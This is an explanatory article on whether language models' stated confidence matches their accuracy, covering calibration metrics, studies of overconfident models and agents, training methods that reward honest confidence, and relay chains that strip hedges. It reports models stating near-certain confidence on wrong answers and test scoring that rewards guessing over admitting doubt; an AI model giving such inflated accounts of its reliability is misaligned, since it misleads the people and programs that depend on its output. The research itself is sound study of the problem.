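# How confident model text gains unearned trust in automated pipelines

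## How one model's text becomes another program's input

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each token according to probabilities learned from existing text. Most people know these models as chatbots, whose answers a person reads and decides whether to believe. Companies also use them to read invoices, fill in medical records and turn documents into database entries, and in these uses another program usually receives the output first. A pipeline is a series of programs, models or people in which each step works on the output of the step before. Earlier steps are upstream of later ones, later steps are downstream, and a handoff is the point where output passes from one step to the next. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, observe that model output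 increasingly goes straight to autonomous agents, which are programs that act on it without supervision.

A pipeline can tolerate mistakes when someone downstream can tell roughly how many to expect and where they are likely to be. The confidence expressed in the text is often the only clue, so it needs to be accurate and to reach the people and programs that rely on the text.

### An ordinary pipeline

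Suppose a company has scans of 1,000 supplier contracts and wants to know when each one comes up for renewal. A language model, the extractor, reads each contract and outputs a renewal date and a confidence percentage. A short script copies the date into a database field. Another language model, the summariser, reads the database and writes a page for the purchasing department. A manager uses the page to plan the year's negotiations.

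Suppose the extractor reports 95% confidence for each of 1,000 dates, and 700 of them are right. Someone who trusted the percentage would expect about 50 wrong dates, but there are 300. The script then drops the percentage because the database has no column for it.

Less of the evidence is available at each step. The extractor receives the whole contract, including any smudged stamp or contradictory clause. The script receives a date and a percentage but stores only the date. The summariser receives 1,000 dates, with no indication of which were copied from a clear heading and which were guessed from an illegible footnote. The manager gets a sentence such as "41 contracts renew before the end of March" and cannot tell from the page that a model read the contracts.

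The gap widens when a statement depends on several entries. If a sentence in the summary needs three correct dates, and errors are independent, its chance of being true is 0.95³, or about 86%, based on the extractor's figures. It is 0.70³, or about 34%, based on the actual error rate.

The pipeline produces an inflated percentage and then loses it. Keeping the percentage would have given the manager a false figure instead of none, and because the figure was the same for every date, it would not have shown which 300 to recheck.

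Leaving out a column for confidence is ordinary software design. Programs commonly exchange data in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields and values, and a developer writes a schema that lists the fields an answer may contain. The guide to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a feature that makes a model's answer fit such a schema, includes a sample for extracting data from research papers, with fields for title, authors, abstract and keywords. The feature requires developers to forbid any field outside the schema and make every field in it compulsory. The answer therefore has no place for doubt unless the developer adds a confidence field or allows an empty value. OpenAI warns in the same guide that the outputs "can still contain mistakes", and that a model may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema.

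Some real systems have had error rates close to the invented one. In *Beyond Logprobs*, Kumar (2026) used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to extract fields from business invoices, and it got about 73% of them right. Kumar also had the model rate its confidence in each entry from 0 to 100. The ratings were so high that every entry passed a cut-off of 50, including the wrong ones. Many of the errors came from hard-to-read scans, where the model transcribed noise without flagging a problem. Kumar considers a silently wrong entry more dangerous than a missing one. The test covered only one model and 267 entries, so the exact figures deserve less weight than the pattern.

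*Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes a prototype for insurance documents that by default filters out extractions with a confidence below 0.7 and flags doubtful claims for human reviewers. That filter would keep all 300 wrong dates from the contracts, because each has a confidence of 0.95.

### Number, wording and form

Text can convey confidence as a number, through its wording, or through its form. A number is the easiest for software to use, because a program can sort by it or compare it with a threshold, but it leaves out the reason for the doubt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense separate uncertainty that comes from an ambiguous input from uncertainty that comes from a gap in the model's knowledge. A contract with two contradictory renewal clauses and a contract that refers to a statute the model has never encountered might both get a confidence score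 of 60%, though the first needs a lawyer's decision and the second needs someone to look up the statute.

Hedges such as "may" or "I am not sure" mark a claim as uncertain. People understand them easily, but a program has to convert them into a form it can use. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, give the example of a rule that turns "I am not very sure" into 0.3. They caution that a hedge may reflect a style of speech the model picked up in training more than any real difference in reliability. In an experiment described by UC Irvine (2025), researchers did the reverse, matching the phrasing of each answer to the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure the answer is A" at the low end.

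A filled field, a citation or a tidy table implies that somebody found the information and put it where it belongs. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, and scored the form of each answer separately from the values inside it. On written text, GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON in 99.97% of cases, but only 82.5% of its values matched the reference answer. The best model reached 83.0%. In one record, the source gave a product's target market as "15 to 35 years" and a model entered "25 to 35". The entry has the correct type and a plausible value, so only a comparison with the source would reveal the error.

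The benchmark probably understates the models' performance, because it demands an exact match, so "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "USA", and because the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could. The researchers also work for a vendor in this market. Even so, the gap between form and content is too wide for scoring alone to explain. In a smaller test on meeting transcripts, forcing three of the models to follow the schema did little to improve content, changing the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

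Token probabilities, which the model assigns internally to each token it produces, are another signal of confidence. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give 0.684. Because the product shrinks as answers get longer, researchers often use the geometric mean instead, here 0.88. Token probabilities can disagree with the percentages a model states in its text, and a downstream program normally receives only the text.

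### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence is calibrated when it agrees with accuracy. In symbols,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

for every value of *p*. Among all the claims a model gives 80%, about 80% should be true. This is a property of groups of claims, and no single answer can show it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short. The researcher sorts *N* answers into *M* bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin *B* by its share of the answers:

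$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

All 1,000 contract dates fall into one bin, with confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.70, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25. The result depends on where the researcher draws the bins, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel out.

The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

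$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A right date stated at 95% confidence scores 0.05², or 0.0025, and a wrong one scores 0.95², or 0.9025. With 700 right dates and 300 wrong ones, the average is about 0.27. The measure favors honest confidence because, if an answer has a true chance *q* of being right, the expected score for stating *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

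Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which neither ECE nor a statement about averages can establish. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet. Suppose you draw one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets you would win, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Because only the order matters, inflating every confidence without changing the order leaves AUROC the same.

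The table applies the three measures to four possible extractors. Each gets the same 700 of 1,000 dates right, and they differ only in the percentages they attach.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every date | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 70% for every date | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 600 dates (540 right), 40% for 400 dates (160 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
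| The same two groups, at 98% and 88% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

An extractor that attaches 70% confidence to every date is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find errors. If the company can recheck 400 contracts, a flat 70% forces it to pick them at random, and it will catch about 120 of the 300 wrong dates. With the 90/40 split, it can recheck the 400 contracts marked 40% and catch 240. If the scores were inflated to 98% and 88%, sorting by confidence would still identify the same 400 contracts, but a script that accepts anything above 80% would accept all 1,000.

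In published measurements, better calibration does not always come with better ranking of answers by confidence. Wang and Zhang asked models to reason and then state a confidence. GPT-5-mini, on questions about a passage of text, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.68. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered 26% of a harder set correctly and had an ECE of 0.64, but its AUROC was 0.73. It was slightly better at ranking its answers despite being far worse calibrated, although the question sets differed. Kumar's invoice extractor had an ECE of 0.163, a Brier score of 0.213 and an AUROC of 0.692. Since 73% of entries were right, assigning 73% confidence to every entry would have given a better Brier score, about 0.196. The model's own percentages therefore scored worse than one fixed number, even though they carried some information about which entries were wrong.

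The fewer errors a pipeline can tolerate, the better its model's confidence must separate correct answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that AUROC, a measure of this separation, mostly lies between 0.70 and 0.85 in published tests on factual questions. In the paper's simulation, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71 could reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, but it would also withhold 52% of its correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them.

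A company choosing an extractor will rarely find calibration figures in the developer's documents. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every report gave results on dozens of tests, but none included calibration.

### Laundering, automation bias and hallucination

In confidence laundering, an uncertain output comes to look reliable because its stated uncertainty was lost or its format looks official. Both happened to the contract dates, since the script dropped the percentage and the database field made a guess look like a record. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which brought the term into research on agents, notes that "a structured JSON field appears validated".

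Earlier uses of the phrase did not require a handoff. *The Epistemic Suite* (2025) applies it to a single AI answer that presents uncertainty as confident knowledge. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) applies it to weak statistical evidence that gains credibility from professional formatting, and notes that the practice is older than AI. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) describes a related idea, "semantic laundering", in which a weakly supported claim is treated as well supported after passing through a tool or model, although nobody has added an observation or a valid inference. This happens to the renewal date if the summariser queries the database and treats the reply as a fact on file. United Nations University's *Invisible Handshake* adds that when several AI systems refine one another's output, the result can look like independent confirmation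 even though the systems rely on similar data and assumptions.

Hallucination, unlike laundering, is a false statement made at the source. The extractor hallucinates when it invents a renewal date, whatever the script does next. Laundering also affects true statements. All 1,000 dates lost their percentage, so even the 700 correct ones look better supported than they are. Yona and colleagues prefer a narrower definition of hallucination that counts only errors stated without suitable qualification. Under that definition, a handoff can create a hallucination. If the extractor writes "possibly 1 March" and the script stores "1 March", the manager reads a confident error that the model never made.

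Automation bias is the receiver's tendency to follow an automated aid without enough checking, or to miss what the aid fails to flag. A manager who cancels a supplier because the summary gives the wrong date makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a contract because the summary left it out makes an error of omission. Psychologists studied both errors in aircraft cockpits long before language models existed. Laundered text makes the bias harder to resist because it lacks the cues that might have prompted a check, but people can also over-trust an aid that clearly displays uncertainty.

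### Questions for each case

Finding out whether a pipeline gives its output unearned trust requires answering three questions, each with a different kind of evidence.

- **Is the confidence right at the source?** A researcher can answer this by comparing stated confidence with known answers, using the measures above.
- **Does it survive the handoff?** This requires a comparison of the text before and after it passes to the next component, to see whether the number or the hedge is still there and still has the same strength.
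- **Does the receiver use it well?** Here the researcher keeps the claim fixed, changes the confidence attached to it, and observes whether the receiving program or person checks more when the confidence is low.

For the contracts, the answer to the first two questions is no. The third remains unanswered because the manager never had a confidence figure to use. The answers also affect one another. Passing on an inflated 95% may do more harm than dropping it if the manager would otherwise have spot-checked a few contracts. Even an accurate 40% makes no difference if the script receiving it stores every date regardless.

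## Does a model's stated confidence match its accuracy?

Researchers have been asking language models how sure they are since at least 2022, when Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained a model to express its uncertainty in words. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that large models trained on human feedback could sometimes give useful confidence estimates, but Miao Xiong and colleagues, in a paper first released the same year, found systematic overconfidence, especially on harder tasks. Measurements from 2026 cover more models, and the gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranges from slight to extreme, depending largely on how hard the questions are for the model.

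### Small models on hard questions

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) measured some of the widest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy. Their findings on confidence come from five openly available models: Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each has between 3 and 7.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single graphics card.

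Each model answered 500 questions from each of five tests. Three tests involve classifying text by sentiment, by news topic, or by whether one sentence follows from another. ARC-Challenge has four-option science questions, and MMLU-Pro has harder, ten-option questions from many academic subjects. The researchers presented every question in five ways, such as with the instruction first, with three solved examples, or with a request to reason step by step. After each answer, they asked the model for its confidence as a decimal between 0 and 1. They also recorded the token probability of the answer letter as a share of the total probability the model gave to all valid letters.

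On MMLU-Pro, average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. It was also 25 to 60 points above the average token probability for the same answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence minus accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.7% | 78 points | 0.783 | 0.497 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.7% | 60 points | 0.625 | 0.085 |
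| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.9% | 67 points | 0.673 | 0.315 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.5% | 71 points | 0.707 | 0.125 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 61 points | 0.608 | 0.192 |

Adding the first two columns gives average stated confidences of roughly 83% to 98%, but the models were right less than a third of the time. Random guessing among ten options would be right 10% of the time, so Gemma-3-4B was barely more accurate than chance even though its stated confidence was near certainty.

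The difficulty of the test accounts for part of the gap. A model that is right 16% of the time can be overconfident by up to 84 points, while one that is right 90% of the time can be overconfident by at most 10. On the four easier tests, stated confidence was usually about as well calibrated as token probability, and sometimes better. This may be partly luck, since a model that always states high confidence looks well calibrated on any test where its accuracy is also high.

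The request offered 0.8 as a sample reply, which could also have pushed the numbers up. Karmakar and Chatterjee repeated the measurement with a differently worded question that asked for a percentage. The gap changed by less than 10 points for four of the five models. For Llama-3.2-3B it fell from 60 points to 32, but the 32 comes from only one of the five phrasings of the question. The second request also included a high sample reply, 75%, so the comparison does not fully rule out that the example affected the results.

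Mistral-7B gave a readable confidence number for 0.2% of the sentiment questions with one version of the prompt and for 99% with another. A developer who tested only the second version would have no warning that the confidence field could come back empty.

The study covers small models answering multiple-choice questions in English, so it gives no reason to expect a gap of 60 to 78 points from a larger model or an easier task. The more general finding is that stated confidence stayed high when accuracy fell sharply.

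### Why a threshold may not help

GPT-4o's stated confidence on MMLU-Pro was far above its accuracy, and almost as high on wrong answers as on right ones. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 of the test's questions as the starting point for an experiment on debate. Of the 24,500 answers, 75% were right. Stated confidence averaged 99.45 out of 100 on the right answers and 97.20 on the wrong ones. The overall average was about 98.9, or 24 points above accuracy.

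Suppose a pipeline accepts any answer with a confidence of at least 80% and sends the rest to a person. The 6,094 wrong answers had an average confidence of 97.2%, and no answer can score above 100%, so at most 14% of them could have scored below 80%. The pipeline would therefore accept at least 86% of the wrong answers, or more than 5,200. Raising the cut-off to 90% would still let through at least 72%.

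A cut-off of 99% might do better, but the averages alone can't confirm that. The confidence scores on wrong answers had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, nearly three times the 2.25-point difference between the two averages, which suggests that many wrong answers scored at or near 100 and a smaller number scored well below. To set such a precise cut-off, a developer would need a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and would have to check the cut-off again whenever a new prompt or model shifted the scores by a point or two.

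Token probabilities were only a little more helpful. They averaged 91.69 on right answers and 87.14 on wrong ones, with standard deviations of 16 and 20 points.

### Newer models and longer tasks

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, asked an agent for its confidence at every step of a multi-step task. The agent reported its confidence in its current action and its estimated chance of eventually succeeding, and the researchers compared the second figure with the outcome.

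In the first experiment, an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, looked up articles to answer 300 questions from the HotpotQA test. It succeeded on 66% of them. At the first step, its forecasts of success were on average 17 percentage points too low. They rose relative to the real success rate at every later step, and by the sixth they were 32 points too high. Pooling all the steps gave a calibration error of 0.125, which hides the larger, opposite errors at the first and sixth steps. A standard statistical correction reduced the pooled error to 0.028 but left the overconfidence at the late steps almost unchanged.

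The researchers then gave the same questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier model from Google, on 28 August 2026. It succeeded on 72% of them, more than the older, weaker model, but its forecasts were too high at every step. They were about 25 points too high early in the task and 61 points too high late in the task, although the late figure is based on only 13 forecasts. Its pooled calibration error was 0.248, twice the older model's.

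Longer tasks produced the same drift. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, agents had up to 50 steps to finish a job.

| Agent's model | Success rate | Forecast error, steps 1–10 | Forecast error, steps 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 12 points too low | 42 points too high |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 30 points too high | 83 points too high |

Successful runs tend to finish early, so the runs still going at step 41 are mostly failures. An agent could therefore improve its forecast of success by lowering it as the steps run out, but these agents did not lower theirs nearly enough. A simple formula using only the step number predicted success better than either agent's own forecast. For the Llama agent, a forecast from a successful run was higher than one from a failed run only 29% of the time, so reversing its forecasts would have distinguished successes from failures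 better.

By contrast, both agents rated their individual steps as less reliable than they were, although the researchers leniently counted any step as correct if it did not lengthen the remaining route to the goal. But at the first error in a run, both agents' confidence in the action averaged about 85%, and no more than 10% of those runs went on to succeed.

A developer might estimate the chance that a whole task succeeds by multiplying the model's confidence in each step. Lin and colleagues tested this on chains of four separate questions. Calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 on single questions but 0.36 to 0.53 on the chains, mainly because multiplication compounded the overconfidence in each answer.

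This evidence does not clearly show whether overconfidence has shrunk in the newest models. The Gemini result is evidence against a general improvement, but it covers one model, one set of 300 questions and short tasks. Wang and Zhang found low calibration error for GPT-5-mini, which shows that a recent model can be very well calibrated when its input contains the answer. Developers' technical reports do not resolve the question because they tend to omit calibration.

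### Why models overstate their confidence

One common explanation for overconfidence is training on human preferences. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually show people pairs of its answers and ask which they prefer. They train a second model to predict those choices, then train the first to produce answers that the second scores highly. If people tend to prefer assured answers to hesitant ones, this process rewards assurance whether or not the answer is right.

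The mechanism is plausible, but little evidence isolates it. Lin and colleagues note that the calibration of stated confidence depends on a model's size and on how its developers trained it to follow human wishes. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared finished models, and caution that their results cannot show which part of a training recipe caused which effect. Tian's early finding also complicates the explanation, because the models that sometimes gave useful confidence estimates had been trained on human feedback.

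Another explanation is how tests are scored. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, and any chance above zero makes guessing score better on average than abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that training and testing under such rules teach models to guess when they should admit doubt.

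A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, a guess with chance *q* of being right has an expected score of

$$q - k(1-q),$$

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays above 50%. With a penalty of three points, it pays above 75%, and the guess with a 10% chance now expects to lose 2.6 points.

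Right-or-wrong scoring also gives the stated percentage no effect on the reward. In a common form of training for reasoning models, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A model that writes "99% sure" beside a wrong answer scores the same as one that writes "20% sure", so the reward does not train the model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy. In experiments described below, confidence changes sharply when the reward includes the stated percentage, which supports this explanation.

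### Signals inside the model

A model may have usable information about its own uncertainty even when the confidence it states is inaccurate. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for such information and tested whether it affects what models do.

Researchers gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the token probability of its chosen answer. The raw probabilities were far too extreme, so the researchers calibrated them with temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The best constant was 4.1. With only two options, dividing by 4.1 would turn a raw probability of 99% into about 75%.

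The researchers then asked the same questions again with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them. The corrected probabilities from the first round predicted when it would abstain, with an effect about ten times larger than that of question difficulty or the other factors tested. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its corrected confidence was about 77%.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They took its average activity on questions where it was confident and subtracted its average activity on questions where it was not. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions made it abstain on 7% of them, while subtracting it made it abstain on 66.5%. The intervention worked mostly by moving probability between the real answers and the option to abstain, which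 supports the view that an internal signal of confidence drives the choice to answer or abstain.

This is good evidence that the signal exists and has effects, but results are mixed on how well it predicts whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o's corrected token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.90. Gemma's scored only 0.62, and a direct reading of its internal activity did no better, at 0.59. Abstaining cut GPT-4o's wrong answers from 36% of all questions to 13%, but it also cut right answers from 64% to 30%.

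Stated confidence predicted correctness less well than corrected token probability in all four models tested, which included DeepSeek and Qwen models. The two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict when a model would abstain even when the researchers already knew the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure captures only part of a richer internal state.

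A developer who wants to use this signal might write "answer only if you are more than 80% sure" into the prompt. The researchers tested such instructions with thresholds from 0 to 100%. Raising the threshold made GPT-4o abstain more often, but the model did not apply the threshold literally. When its corrected confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a stated threshold of only about 46%. The same instruction had almost no effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded it. Developers therefore need to test a prompt's threshold on the model they plan to use.

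### What models mean by "likely"

The probability a model assigns to a hedge such as "unlikely" when reading it is separate from how often the model is right when it uses that hedge in its own writing.

Models and people assign fairly similar numbers to expressions of probability. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate 11 such expressions from 0 to 100. They compared the replies with averages from 20 older studies of human readers. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and agreed with them about "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the expressions in between, the models gave somewhat higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree among themselves about that word more than any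 other.

If a model also uses its higher numbers when choosing a word, a patient who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will picture a smaller risk than the model's figure. The paper's abstract emphasises this upward shift for negative words, but the shift was only about 2 points larger for negative words than for positive ones, and the researchers call that difference suggestive.

Another experiment tested whether models use confidence phrases consistently. A model chose a phrase for a given number, then converted the phrase back into a number in a separate query. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 26.8 for GPT-5.4-nano and 27.0 for Mistral-7B. Always answering 50 would have given an average error of only 25 points, so for the smallest models the conversion can destroy all the information in the original number.

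Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied the second question, and their results look very different. They asked models to answer test questions using hedges from a list, then fitted a score to each hedge based on whether the answers containing it were correct. They compared these scores with human ratings for 115 phrases.

| Phrase | Score fitted to GPT-4o's answers | Human rating |
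|---|---|---|
| absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

These scores come from science questions and describe how the phrases worked as signals of a correct answer. In this test, "I think" was a better signal than "very likely". The scores do not show that GPT-4o interprets "very likely" as 36%, and the results of Petridis and colleagues suggest that it interprets the phrase much as a person would. The two studies are consistent if a model has learned the ordinary meaning of a hedge but does not choose its hedges according to how often it is right.

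The individual scores deserve some caution. The researchers fitted them on 300 questions per test, so the score for a rarely used phrase may depend on a handful of answers, and a score of exactly zero for "likely" is doubtful. Several phrases also have identical scores, which suggests that there was too little data to distinguish them.

The mismatch still matters for software that converts hedges to numbers using a table of what people mean by them. On a set of school mathematics problems, such a table gave GPT-4o's answers an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance. The fitted scores raised it to about 0.6. Scores fitted to one model worked reasonably well on others, but a table fitted to the model in use is safer.

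### Training a model to state its confidence

If models overstate because the number carries no consequences, the obvious remedy is to reward accurate numbers. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model with a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer stated with confidence *p*, and −*p*² for a wrong one. As with the Brier score, the honest number earns the most. For an answer with a true chance *q* of being right, the expected reward is

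$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = q^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The first term grows with *q*, so the model still gains by answering correctly.

On factual questions, training reduced the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed, from 35% to 36%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that was right 36% of the time and gave every answer 36% confidence would score about 0.23, so the trained model had also learned to give higher confidence to answers that were more likely to be correct. The share of errors that the researchers class as strongly overconfident fell from 89% to 4%.

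Guo and colleagues also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning when it was unsure of a fact, so that software could look the fact up before the model settled on an answer. The reward was 5 points for a right answer without the marker, 3.5 for a right answer with it, 0 for a wrong answer with it, and −2 for a wrong answer without it. With these rewards, using the marker earns more points on average whenever the chance of being right is below about 57%. After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%, but some of that gain may come from better formatting, because the model finished with a properly labelled answer only 59% of the time before training and almost always did afterwards.

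In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for stating a number close to a different target, an estimated probability of error. To estimate it, they had the model answer each training question several times, measured how much the answers varied in meaning, and converted that variation into a probability using answers already marked right or wrong. The model learned to state this number as a separate step after answering, which left its answers unchanged.

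| Method | ECE, trivia and search questions | AUROC, same questions | ECE, unseen mathematics | AUROC, unseen mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Reward based on the Brier score | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Reward based on variation between answers | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

Both rewards taught the model to rank its answers much better, and some of that ability carried over to mathematics problems outside the training data. Calibration carried over only with the reward based on variation. The Brier reward left the model as miscalibrated on mathematics as it had been before training. A company that trains a model on one kind of document should therefore measure calibration again before using the model on another. Jenane and colleagues tested a single small model, so it is too early to say that their reward is generally better.

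Training can also bring a model's average confidence closer to its accuracy without making it better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined three small reasoning models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of their answers to mathematics problems had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B with a reward algebraically equivalent to the one Guo and colleagues used. The model's stated confidence mostly shifted from one high value to another. Calibration error fell, but AUROC did not rise.

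The cause is that this kind of training has the model produce several answers and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. A number that the model almost never writes almost never has a chance to be rewarded, so training corrects the model most slowly where its habit is strongest. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right and chooses between saying 95% and saying 30%. If it says 30% only once in a hundred tries, the push toward 30% is about 25 times weaker than if it said each number half the time.

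The trained model's confidence also fell only slightly on harder problems. Its accuracy dropped by 39% from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, while its average confidence dropped by less than 10%.

Wang and colleagues propose breaking the habit before reward-based training begins. They have the model answer each question 50 times and give each answer a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, its right answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The researchers pick equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model practises writing low numbers as often as high ones. It learns the reasoning only from correct answers, to avoid copying mistakes. Across 16 tests and five reward-based training methods,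 this preparation reduced calibration error and helped the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, while accuracy stayed similar.

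## A message relayed through a hundred model calls

An accurate percentage or a well-placed "possibly" helps the receiver only if it is still in the message when it arrives. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested whether such details last through a version of the telephone game, in which players whisper a message down a line. Each player was a separate call to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, with no memory of earlier calls. It received the previous player's text and an instruction to "share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent". They ran 100 chains of 100 calls for each starting text. At the end of each chain, one more call rewrote the last message for a human reader.

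### What survives from a news article

The first study used an invented 195-word article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers marked 26 items in it, including names, dates, amounts, quotations and hedges, and tracked which remained after each call. After 100 calls, an average of 8.8 items (34%) remained, and the text had shrunk to about 50 words. Most of the loss came in the first 20 calls, after which the number of items barely changed. The call that rewrote the text for a person restored almost none of the lost items.

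Some kinds of information lasted far longer than others. The city's name survived in every chain. For other details, the half-life is the number of calls it would take for half the chains to lose them. It was more than 100 calls for sums of money and quantities, one to three for quotations, percentages and durations, and one for hedges. A pipeline with a single summarising step could therefore lose about half its hedges.

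That last figure is based on only two phrases: the budget is "likely to increase", and the mayor "acknowledged concerns" about competing priorities. The second is closer to a report of somebody's opinion than to an expression of doubt. A chain can also lose a hedge by dropping the whole claim, which doesn't mislead anyone about how certain the claim was. Ghafouri and Ferrara report that assertions often remained after their hedges were lost, but they give no count.

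One passage shows how this can happen. In the article, councilman Robert Tran, who voted against the plan, argues that the timeline is unrealistic and the budget likely to increase, citing a 2019 parks project that went 40% over budget. In the relayed version that human readers later saw, the library project has "a high probability of schedule delays" and potential overruns of up to 40%. This version presents an opponent's opinion as an unattributed risk assessment and turns the overrun from one past project into an upper limit for this one.

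Several small edits can produce such a change. Suppose one call shortens "Tran argued that the budget was likely to increase" to "critics expect the budget to increase". The next call writes "the budget is expected to increase", and a third writes "the budget will increase". Each edit looks minor compared with the previous message. Because each call receives only that message, no later call can restore Tran's name or his uncertainty.

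Ghafouri and Ferrara's examples show that relaying can add information to a message, although they describe it as compression, in which information is lost and nothing replaces it. The relayed library article dates the start of the work to January 2024, but the original says only "January". In a later study, a plain announcement of a new job in Seattle reached readers as a note about someone who needed housing near a light-rail line, a need the original never mentioned.

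### Strong and weak claims converge

The second study measured confidence directly. The researchers wrote ten short texts about whether artificial sweeteners help people manage their weight. The most hedged one calls the connection "speculative", and the most extreme calls weight loss "a biological certainty". They sent each text through 100 chains and scored its assertiveness from 0 to 10 as it moved through each chain.

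At the start, the scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2, a spread of 4.81 points. After 100 calls the spread was 0.60, and all ten texts averaged close to 4.4. The four most hedged texts rose by 0.51 to 1.78 points, and the five most assertive fell by 1.29 to 2.60.

The library article suggests that relaying removes doubt, and the sweetener texts show that it also removes excessive certainty. Both results make sense if relaying pushes text toward a moderately confident style. Speculative claims then sound surer than they should, overblown claims sound milder, and the receiver can no longer tell them apart. A test that measured only average assertiveness would miss much of this, because the increases and decreases partly cancel out.

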